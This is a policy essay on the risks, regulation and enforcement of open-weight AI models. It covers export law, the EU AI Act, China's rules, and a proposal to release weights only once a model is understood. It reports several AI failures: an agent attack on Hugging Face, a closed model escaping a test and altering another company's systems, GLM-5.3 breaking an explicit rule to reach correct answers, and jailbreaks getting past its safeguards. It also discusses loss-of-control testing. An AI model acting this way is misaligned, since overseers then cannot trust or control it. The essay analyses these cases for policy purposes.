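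Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, and it wants to keep selling them to China, which Amodei opposes. Huang and Amodei had already clashed over these sales in April, when Huang called it "madness" to compare them to supplying nuclear weapons to North Korea, Hong reported. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors.

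But commercial interests don't fully explain these companies' positions. Amodei rejected a ban on American use of Chinese models, even though his post says a ban would protect US AI companies from competition. Google and OpenAI, whose businesses also depend on closed models, signed the letter after it was first published. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's security concerns credible but noted that restrictions might favour large AI companies.

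### Brockman's warning

In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more specific warning in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and that the next one, due at the end of the month, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, after a delay for outside testing.

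Brockman urged companies to use AI to find and fix their weak points before attackers did. He recommended several OpenAI products by name, though he added that competitors sold similar ones. OpenAI therefore stood to gain both from customers who bought its security tools and from customers who grew wary of a free competitor. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* made fun of the remedy but acknowledged that Brockman might be right.

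In the same post, OpenAI admits that it had underestimated its own models' ability to hack real systems. That admission deserves more trust than the sales advice because it didn't serve OpenAI's commercial interests.

### What an interest does and doesn't show

If OpenAI would have issued its warning whether or not open models were dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of serious danger should still think so after reading it. The fact that OpenAI profits from the fear is no reason to lower that estimate, since the danger doesn't depend on who warns about it.

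A speaker's interest in a claim matters most when readers have to take the speaker's word for it. Readers don't have to rely on Brockman's word that open models are a few months behind, because the UK AI Security Institute had already measured the lag. The prediction about GLM-5.3 relied much more on Brockman's judgement, so Brockman's interest was a good reason to want other evidence. Anyone can check that Hugging Face's defenders used an open model, regardless of what Nvidia earns from the story. But the letter's claim that openness may make AI safer overall needs much more support than its signatories supply.

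A company's interests also affect which questions it pays to study. In late September, Anthropic released a report arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The report could be entirely accurate, but Anthropic has less reason to study how many attacks the same model has helped stop.

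### Closed laboratories compete too

The market also rewards closed laboratories for neglecting control. In July, the month its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 20 per cent and its number of business customers by 32 per cent, according to The Next Web. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only on 21 July, so customers had little time to react, but these figures don't suggest that they punished the company. At the end of the month OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. This may have been a sensible reorganisation, but the timing was strange so soon after the attack.

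The newsletter Interconnects predicts that pressure to grow revenue will prevent any lasting caution at the closed laboratories, and concludes that the world needs more open models close to the frontier. The prediction is plausible, but the conclusion is less convincing because open models add to that pressure. A closed laboratory charges high prices during the few months when no one else has a model as good. When open models catch up faster, the laboratory has less time to earn back its training costs and more reason to rush out its next model.

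Companies with closed models also put pressure on one another to cut prices. Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below similar models, and Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories' "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. If its competitors cut prices too, agents will become cheaper to run, and people will run more of them, including on closed models. This price competition would continue even if companies stopped releasing weights.

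Some forces push in the other direction. Amodei has called for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, and did so to encourage others to follow. According to the group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models by requesting information, and its chair reported no resistance from the company. The group still doubts that this oversight is independent enough. A closed provider could also lose customers if its agents did something terrible, whereas an anonymous person running a derivative model may face no such loss.

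More than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories signed a petition in July asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, which suggests that they don't expect their employers to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI, but added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each capable open model would make that excuse easier to use, because it gives the closed laboratories another threat to defend against and another competitor.

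## What laws and licences can enforce

Companies that benefit from publishing weights have little reason to stop on their own, so keeping the most capable models closed would probably take a law. Authorities can enforce a law only against people they can find and penalise. Before publication, they need to regulate only one developer, which has an office, a bank account and many chips, but after the first download they would have to regulate anyone with a copy.

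| Where a rule could act | Whom it can reach | What it can do after the first download |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The few companies with very large computing clusters | Nothing about that model, though it can affect the next one |
| The decision to publish | The developer | Penalise the developer, but not recover the copies |
| Hosting sites | Companies such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Remove public copies, which slows down new users |
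| Licences | Users whom the developer can identify and sue | Support a lawsuit against a known company |
| Computing power | Chip sellers, cloud companies and data centre owners | Stop a large model from running on their machines |
| The person running a copy | People whom investigators can identify | Punish harm, or stop it once somebody reports it |

### Training

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is expensive and hard to hide. Governments have mostly asked the companies that train these models for information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required US developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

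A threshold of this kind is easy to check but misses efficient models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active weight per token. DeepSeek's v3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 per cent of the computing power set as the US threshold, yet it was one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024. A rule based on training compute also applies whether or not a developer plans to publish its model's weights. This is an advantage for anyone worried about accidents inside laboratories, but it makes the rule poorly targeted at open weights.

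### Why US export law leaves published weights alone

Export law is the main tool the US government already has for keeping technology out of foreign hands. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology under these rules, because the weights and architecture together are the whole working model.

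But the regulations don't apply to "published" technology and software, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting material on a public website counts as publishing it. A developer might therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one engineer in Shanghai, but not to post them publicly. The exemption exists to protect the free exchange of information, including scientific papers and textbooks. The government can narrow it, as the Commerce Department did in 2020 when it excluded ready-to-print files for making guns.

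The government's first attempt to control weights, the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, kept the exemption. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the rule excluded open-weight models and smaller closed ones. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal it. Each release of a better open model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

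The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded from that date, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, nobody is enforcing the controls on weights, and they never covered published weights.

A new US law that forbade publishing model weights might survive a constitutional challenge, but it would probably spend a long time in court. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025), in a legal analysis of limits on AI research, conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably doesn't protect weights. But they think restricting open releases would be a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance, which American courts seldom allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating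 AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the government used export law against two models whose weights were not public. On 10 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. According to RANE (2026), the government acted after Amazon reported that researchers could get past Mythos 5's safeguards.

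At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's announcement in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

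The next day, Z.AI began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* begins its account of the release with this step. Z.AI published the weights on 16 June, four days after the directive. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives that date. InferenceX, a site run by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same date for the creation of the model's Hugging Face page.

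The timing doesn't show that the directive caused the release, since Z.AI must have trained the model well before then. GLM-5.2 also wasn't a full replacement for Fable 5, scoring 1,266 points to Fable 5's 1,587 on a test of long office projects. Still, the best model that many people outside the United States could legally use was now a free download from a company on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. The listing restricts what Americans may send to Z.AI but doesn't stop anyone from downloading the models it releases.

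On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The law firm Steptoe reports that Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter, which the department's AI laboratory had tested. At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House.

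The directive was very effective. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in one evening and later restored one with better safeguards. No official could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 after 16 June, even with Z.AI's help.

The Commerce Department's legal case was weaker. The department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often done this for chip sales to China, but never on this scale. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. Fable users receive answers to their questions, but not the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a competitor can distil a hosted model by training on its answers, but Harvard Law Review doubts that this possibility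 makes every answer an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on similar grounds.

If that objection is right, existing export law covers neither of the usual ways of using a model, because hosting a model sends no controlled item abroad and published weights are exempt. The law would still apply to a company that sent secret weights to a foreign partner, but that is a much smaller part of the problem.

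### US policy since then

In 2024 the US government considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, drew on 332 public comments. It covered large models that might help people make weapons or hack computers, or that might evade human control by deception. NTIA found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks, measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and be ready to restrict access later.

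Waiting for evidence of harm is harder to justify for published weights than for mistakes that can be corrected, because the weights can't be recalled. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it. Its advice to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones was more useful than waiting. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute now measure this lag, but the United States has no rule that ties release decisions to their results.

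The current US administration leaves open models out of its pre-release reviews. An executive order of June 2026 set up a system for companies to voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for this system. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the review applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though an open-weight model might be reviewed later after a breakthrough.

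Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy argues that this plan was no reason to test the successor less. Tests can also measure what a model can do without its safeguards, which answers the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip them out. A government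 would want to know about those capabilities before the weights are published more than afterwards.

The US government has not banned Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had blacklisted no Chinese developer for distilling American models, and that officials were relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases. Lawfare describes tougher proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that sanctions were "on the table". These measures would protect American companies from competition as well as reduce any danger, and a ban on Chinese models would not cover equally capable American ones.

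### What Europe asks of developers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document the model for regulators and give information to businesses that build on it, unless they publish the weights under an open licence. European Commission guidelines from 2025 don't treat a licence as open if it limits who may use the model or for what, so Meta's Llama licence doesn't qualify.

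The exemption does not cover a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, even if it is open. A voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. DeepSeek's v3 falls below the threshold, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations by the estimate above, though the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

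Unlike the American review, the Act gives the most capable open models much the same duties as closed ones. From August 2026, it also lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model. A withdrawal order would end the official download but wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. The Commission would also find it harder to collect a fine from a Chinese start-up with no European office than from Meta.

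People who modify a model usually have no duties as its developer. Under the guidelines, they take on those duties if their own training uses more than about a third as many calculations as the original training. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If our clinic fine-tunes it on 5,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 405 billion × 10 million, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, roughly a five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

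This spares the clinic a lot of paperwork. But removing all of Llama's refusals also takes very few calculations, so the guidelines treat that derivative the same way. A small amount of computation can change a model's behaviour a lot. The EU could have based the test on what changed, but then someone would have to check hundreds of thousands of derivatives.

### China's undecided position

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so Beijing's decisions may matter more than anyone else's. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Beijing evidently did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

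In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, and some observers concluded that the matter was settled. Webster points out that Xi also stressed security and asked for better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials use "control" more broadly than AI researchers do, but the term would presumably cover an AI system that nobody could stop. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown on open source, because people in China already have to identify themselves to get online. Webster thinks a hacking threat is a more likely reason.

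China's existing rules for generative AI mostly apply to services for the public, such as a chatbot for Chinese users. A company that uses a model only internally generally doesn't have to follow them. As in Europe, a modified model that is kept private receives little regulatory scrutiny.

RANE, citing Reuters, reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions that might include open weights. The draft that the commerce ministry published on 16 October was milder. According to AsiaOne, it covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

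The word "already" could matter. Weights already on the internet would be exempt, much as they are in the United States. But if a company needed even a simplified licence before publishing a new model, Beijing could refuse it while the weights were still private. That would be a stronger control over publication than anything in American export law. It is unclear whether China intends to use licensing this way, and the ministry also has economic reasons to want releases to continue.

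### Hosting sites and the LLaMA leak

If a developer publishes a dangerous model, a government can act against the sites where people get it. MacCarthy notes that most users rely on Hugging Face or the big American cloud companies, all of which a US ban could cover. Removing a model from them would make it harder to find and less respectable, and most businesses would stop using it.

The files themselves would survive. In 2023 Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users send one another pieces of a file without needing a central site to host it. NTIA cites this as an example of a download that no single party controls. Size is only a modest obstacle, since even a model as large as GLM-5.2 can be sent over an ordinary connection in a day or two.

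In 2023 Meta tried to stop the spread of a leaked model. On 24 February it had announced LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or helped people download them, and some sites complied, but the models kept circulating. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

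The leak of Meta's weights is better evidence against sharing weights with large numbers of outsiders on trust than for the common claim that weights can't be kept secret, since a company that gives no outsiders a copy has far fewer people to watch. The leak is also strong evidence of the limits of takedowns, because Meta had a legal claim, a large legal department and an early start, and still could not get the weights back.

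### Licences

A licence relies on the user's promise, so it works best on users who would have behaved well anyway. NTIA notes that licences with ethical restrictions are hard to enforce. A developer has to discover the breach, which may be happening on a private machine, then identify the user and sue in a country whose courts will help. Whether copyright covers weights is also unsettled, and without it a developer could rely only on a contract.

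Llama's terms forbid military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta said this was unauthorised but could do little else. GLM-5.2 is released under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions and does not forbid military use.

Licences have more influence over large companies, which have lawyers and money to lose. A licence could require a business to keep logs, install safety updates or report runaway agents, and some would comply. It would do little to restrain an anonymous hobbyist, and nothing to restrain an operator who got a copy of the model with the licence already removed.

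### Chips and data centres

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most promising chokepoint because few companies can make chips and a chip, unlike a file, can be in only one place at a time.

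The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, with mixed results. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models by using more efficient methods. Z.AI says it trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Huawei chips and no Nvidia ones.

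Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but the Commerce Department moved to stop this on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department fears that buyers will pass them on.

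This fits export law more neatly than the June directive because it attaches the licence to the chip, so the government doesn't have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. That would give defenders more time before an open model caught up with the best closed ones.

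But the rule depends on who the customer is, not on which model runs on the chips, so a German company can still rent a server to run GLM-5.2 or a derivative without safeguards. The controls may even encourage publication. Webster notes that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If they publish the weights, customers can supply their own chips.

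A rule aimed at loss of control would have to apply to the people who run large models, whatever their nationality. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. A cloud company, for example, knows who pays for each server. It could check the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a very capable model, require an emergency contact, and shut down a server that was attacking others.

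The company would find it much harder to tell which model a customer was running. It could compare files on its disks with a list of digital fingerprints of banned models, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so any modified copy would pass. Inspecting the running program would be more reliable but would expose the clinic's recordings. Rules based on the size of the rental and on reported behaviour are less precise, but they don't require anyone to read customers' data.

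### Would a ban need extreme surveillance?

To stop every copy of a dangerous open model, the government would have to watch everyone's computer. Small models such as Qwen3.6-27B run on a single graphics card, so no one could find every copy without searching private homes and offices, and even that would miss machines abroad. Many people think a ban could work only with this kind of surveillance, and Dickson raised a similar objection to monitoring all users of open models.

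MacCarthy answers that laws don't have to work perfectly. Governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break the law, and the bans still reduce both. Film piracy is the closest comparison, because films, like model weights, are files that anyone can copy. Governments act against large sites and sellers rather than monitoring every home. They have never come close to stopping piracy, but most people who want a film watch it legally.

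The comparison has a serious weakness. A studio loses very little money from one more pirated copy of a film, so it can tolerate many remaining copies. In the argument about loss of control, a single copy of a model might be enough to cause it. A ban modelled on copyright law could reduce the number of capable deployments, but it couldn't be expected to eliminate them.

The effect of a ban also depends on who would obey it. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. In the earlier example, there are 9,900 careful operators and 100 careless ones, and each careless operator has a 1 in 100 chance of an uncontained incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident that year is 64 per cent. If a ban stopped every careful operator but only half of the careless ones, the chance would still be about 40 per cent,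 and the world would lose nearly all the model's benefits.

Unlike a criminal, a small firm that forgets to keep logs isn't trying to hide, and it probably rents its server from a well-known company because that is easiest. If cloud companies' checks stopped 90 of the 100 careless operators, or made them take proper precautions, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, even with all the careful operators still at work. Enforcement at the data centre may therefore work better against accidents than against deliberate misuse, since a determined criminal will go to some trouble to avoid it.

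For the largest models, such checks wouldn't need extreme surveillance. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and NTIA observed in 2024 that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders have some effect. Slowing access to that hardware may be enough to prevent many accidents. This would involve checking the identity of customers who rent expensive servers, which is intrusive, but banks already do the same when people open accounts.

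This answer gets weaker as hardware improves. Suppose the number of chips needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs eight chips today would need one in three years, so the same stock of chips could hide it in eight times as many places, and the checks would have to cover them all. A government could keep lowering the rental size that triggers a check, but the threshold would eventually reach machines that ordinary people own. The government would then have to choose between much more intrusive monitoring and relying on defences that had improved in the meantime.

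Checks in one country would also push some operators to other countries. MacCarthy regards this as the real enforcement problem and wants the United States to cooperate with China, using access to the American market as leverage. The two governments already work together against scam centres and child abuse networks. They might cooperate in a similar way against runaway agents, which could damage either country. But a shared rule on large servers would require each government to open its data centres to verification by the other.

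## The proposal to open models only once they are well understood

Governments and developers have the most influence over a model before anyone else has a copy. One proposal tries to make use of that period with two rules:

1. Developers keep their most capable models closed and under strict control.
2. Developers publish a model's weights only once the model is well understood.

Strict control would mean guarding the weights against theft, testing the model where it can't reach the outside world, knowing who uses it, and being able to cut off their access. These rules would barely affect our clinic, since writing up consultations doesn't take the most capable model. They would matter a great deal to companies such as Z.AI and Moonshot, which publish models nearly as capable as the best.

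Several published proposals resemble this one, but they mostly make publication depend on a model's risks rather than on how well people understand it. Read literally, a rule based on understanding alone would let a developer publish a model that everybody fully understood and knew to be dangerous. A sensible version would require that people understand the model well enough to judge its risks and have judged them acceptable.

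### Four published versions

The idea goes back at least to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argued that some models would soon be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Seger and colleagues thought such a model might become safe to publish later, as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved. The case for publishing a model can therefore change without anyone learning more about it. For example, a hospital that fixes the security flaws in its software is safer from a model that can hack.

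In the meantime they recommended staged release, widening access in steps and testing the model between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full model in November. They also recommended structured access, in which researchers and auditors use a model through a controlled service suited to their work. A developer can reverse any of these steps except publishing the weights, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible about the model first.

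In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, come closest to the second rule. They propose tiers of openness instead of a choice between open and closed. A developer would publish a model only given "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

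Toh and Jain come closest to the first rule. They sort AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning are deliberately limited in ability and can have open weights. Systems for research and business come with more checks as they become more capable. Only vetted organisations can use systems at or near the frontier, with every use logged, and the public cannot download the weights.

The scheme rates a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record, then assigns it the highest tier that any of these four measures indicates. The autonomy scale has five levels, from answering single prompts to acquiring resources and starting other agents, and the top two push a system towards the closed tier even if its other abilities would not. This makes the scheme more relevant to loss of control than one based on knowledge of weapons. But others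 can turn a published model into a more autonomous agent after release, so a regulator would have to rate the model by the most autonomous system anyone could build from it.

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI is the only one of the four that a developer of leading open models helped write. Tse and colleagues identified which procedures in an existing set of safety procedures assume that a developer can still monitor or withdraw a model, and adapted them for models where it can't. How much stricter their thresholds are for an open model depends on where people will run it, who might abuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. Since they don't count loss of control among the risks that openness makes worse, their procedure gives little guidance on how to test for that risk.

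### Knowing what a model can do

The simplest meaning of "well understood" is that testers have measured a model's abilities. Even this is harder than it sounds, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October 2026 when it tested whether GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

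The records showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed three settings, which mainly affected how the testing program handled the model's earlier reasoning, and reran the test. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so on none.

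If the institute had published the first result, it would have reported that the new model was weaker than the old one. The model can also score higher than the second result. 日本時事新聞 reports that CAISI got about 9.8 by giving the model three attempts at each task and counting the best. The Japanese testers warn that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open model lacks it, because its users can change the conditions. They also point out that the test left out the other protections in a real browser, so a high score doesn't mean the model can take over somebody's computer.

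A measurement of the base model is also only a starting point for its derivatives, since people can add abilities later.

### Knowing the worst that retraining can do

A developer can learn more about derivatives by making some of the most dangerous ones itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

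The retrained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have been slightly more useful for biology, but it didn't add much to what was already available. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

This is much better evidence than an ordinary test, because it covers derivatives that nobody has made yet. OpenAI also had more money and expertise than most people who would try the same thing. But the study could use only the training methods of 2025, and both fields concern misuse. To study loss of control in the same way, researchers would train the model to copy itself, hide and keep running on a sealed network, then measure how long it lasted while people tried to remove it.

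The model's original aims would hardly matter in such a study. Once the weights are public, people can train derivatives to have nearly any aims, so the developer has to assume that at least one derivative will have very bad aims. The developer can still measure how much that derivative could do. If even a version trained to escape is easy to find and stop, ordinary accidents with the model are unlikely to end in loss of control.

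Unlike OpenAI, Toh and Jain want to know whether a model's safeguards survive hostile retraining. A weak model with flimsy safeguards would fail their test but pass OpenAI's, and gpt-oss is probably such a model. People can still train such safeguards away quickly, so very few models could pass Toh and Jain's stricter test today. Requiring it would in effect ban the publication of capable models until safeguards resist tampering better.

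### Knowing how it works inside, and watching it in use

Interpretability researchers try to explain what the numbers inside a model do. They can find patterns linked to particular behaviours, such as refusing a request, but nobody can yet inspect a large model's weights and list everything it might do. If the second rule required such a list, developers could not yet publish any large model.

Understanding of this kind would carry over to derivatives better than a test score does. Someone who could explain the base model could examine only what had changed, which in the clinic's case is a correction less than 1 per cent of the size of the original weights. The experiments with insecure code showed that a small change can still have a large effect, so the inspector would have to explain the modified model, not just measure the change. Somebody would also have to submit the derivative for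 inspection.

People usually come to trust a technology by using it for a long time without an incident. Suppose a company runs a closed model as an agent for a year and sees no runaways in a million tasks. It can then be 95 per cent confident that the runaway rate is below about 3 per million tasks. If it publishes the weights and 1,000 operators each give the model a million tasks, up to about 3,000 runaways would still be consistent with that record.

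The record would also cover a different system from the one being released. The company's customers used the model with the company's filters, instructions and monitoring, and people who download the weights don't have to use any of these. The company would learn more from a trial if it turned off its safeguards for part of the time, but it would then need very good containment.

### Eleven days with GLM-5.3

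Z.AI came closer to following the second rule with GLM-5.3 than Chinese developers usually do. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would release the weights about two weeks later, after further testing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. Concordia had some stake in praising the delay because it had written the release framework with Z.AI.

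Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more fine-tuning, which included practice at finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company did not intend the model to become so much better at turning flaws into working attacks. The model's score on the company's own test of this skill rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent.

The delay was a short staged release. KrASIA reported that subscribers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's service, while only selected partners and verified users got its most sensitive hacking functions. Z.AI also said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is built into the weights. Z.AI acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control what people did with them.

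Independent assessments of GLM-5.3 followed the release of its weights on 25 August. CAISI published one on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the model could build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

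Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells the safeguarded models that did better in this comparison. Its researchers do say that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, which is an advantage of open weights when a competitor ran the tests. The figure for bypassed safeguards matters less than it seems to, because a determined attacker could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning even if they had resisted every trick. It mostly measures how easily people who wouldn't fine-tune the model can misuse it.

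The finding most relevant to loss of control took about two months to emerge. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular, which asked the released model to carry out 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once. In separate tests, Irregular asked it to find flaws in well-known software and explicitly forbade it to output code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory anyway and used it to reach the right answers.

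Copying remembered code does no harm, but breaking an explicit rule to finish a task would be worrying in an agent with real permissions. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably these models keep to restrictions before giving them more freedom. When it published this advice, people had been downloading GLM-5.3 for nine weeks.

### What the delay achieved

The benefit of a delay depends on whether the tests could change the decision. Let *d* be the chance that a model is too dangerous to publish, and *s* the chance that tests during the delay would reveal this and the developer would then hold back. Let *H* be the harm that publication would do in that case, and *B* the benefit that people lose by waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

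*d* × *s* × *H* > *B*.

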